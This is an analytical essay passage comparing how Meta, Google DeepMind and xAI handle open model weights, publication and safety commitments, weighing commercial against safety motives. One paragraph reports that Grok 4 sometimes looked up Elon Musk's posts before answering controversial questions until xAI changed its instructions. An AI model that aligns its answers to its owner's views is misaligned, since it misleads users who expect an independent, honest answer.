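Meta used to be the strongest Western example of open AI. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, including the largest version, on the day it announced the model. No Western lab had given away a model so close to the frontier. Zuckerberg said openness would not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which let Meta withhold the model from its largest competitors.

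Meta became less open as its spending grew. The Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed developers, and Meta never released the biggest one it had announced. That June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence team. A month later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

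Meta was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic when it closed Muse Spark, which doesn't fit the sceptic's rule that labs close their models once they lead. Like Alibaba, Meta had begun to spend heavily on models it hoped to earn money from directly. A better rule might be that a lab closes its best model once it has a way to sell it and enough money at stake to need the income. DeepSeek, which now has outside investors and a growing business, will soon be in a similar position.

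Safety could also explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated as high risk until safeguards had lowered the risk, and to stop developing one whose risk was critical. Filters protect a hosted model but not published weights, so Meta may have kept the weights closed to honor that promise. A commercial motive would lead to the same choice, so closing Muse Spark is weak evidence for either explanation.

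In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower the barriers for American open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta therefore still releases open models, but as a second product line, as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba do. These releases widen access, and the American ones give companies that distrust Chinese open models an alternative. Muse Glimmer falls short of the standard Meta set in 2024, when it gave away its strongest model. Meta would have to do that again, with a model it could sell, to show that it values openness more than income.

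Zuckerberg has also resisted slowing frontier AI development. In September he implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A delay that a company chooses and times itself restricts it much less than an agreement it cannot leave.

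### Google and xAI

Google's conduct mostly fits that of an established company that wants to protect its business and earn money from AI in several ways. It owns a stake in Anthropic, and in October 2025 it agreed to supply the company with up to a million of its AI chips. A lab that wanted to be the only leader would not supply chips to one of its closest rivals, but a company that sells computing power would. The sale also helps keep American labs in the lead, whether or not Google intended that.

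DeepMind's treatment of research conflicts with Hassabis's hope for a shared international centre. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Business Today noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) that Google has restricted early access to its newest model, but restricted launches are now common and could equally reflect caution or a shortage of chips.

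Google DeepMind has been more generous in science, though less so where Google had a business to protect. It gave researchers free access to more than 200 million protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. But it withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 when it published the work in May 2024, then released it for academic use that November after scientists protested. Google's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, kept the commercial uses.

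xAI publishes old models. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other companies' models. That is a much longer delay than the days or weeks typical of Chinese labs, and it gives away something few customers would still pay for. The company launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised, and published one the following month.

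Musk's stated vision depends on an AI that cares above all about the truth. Soon after Grok 4 launched, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to stop this. A lab that wanted an independent truth-seeker would have tested for this flaw before release, because loyalty to the owner is the most obvious way for the plan to fail.

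Musk has twice supported slowing down. In March 2023, the same month he registered xAI, he signed an open letter that asked all labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. He gave up nothing by signing the letter, since xAI had no model to pause, and a slowdown in 2026 would have helped xAI, which was trying to catch up.
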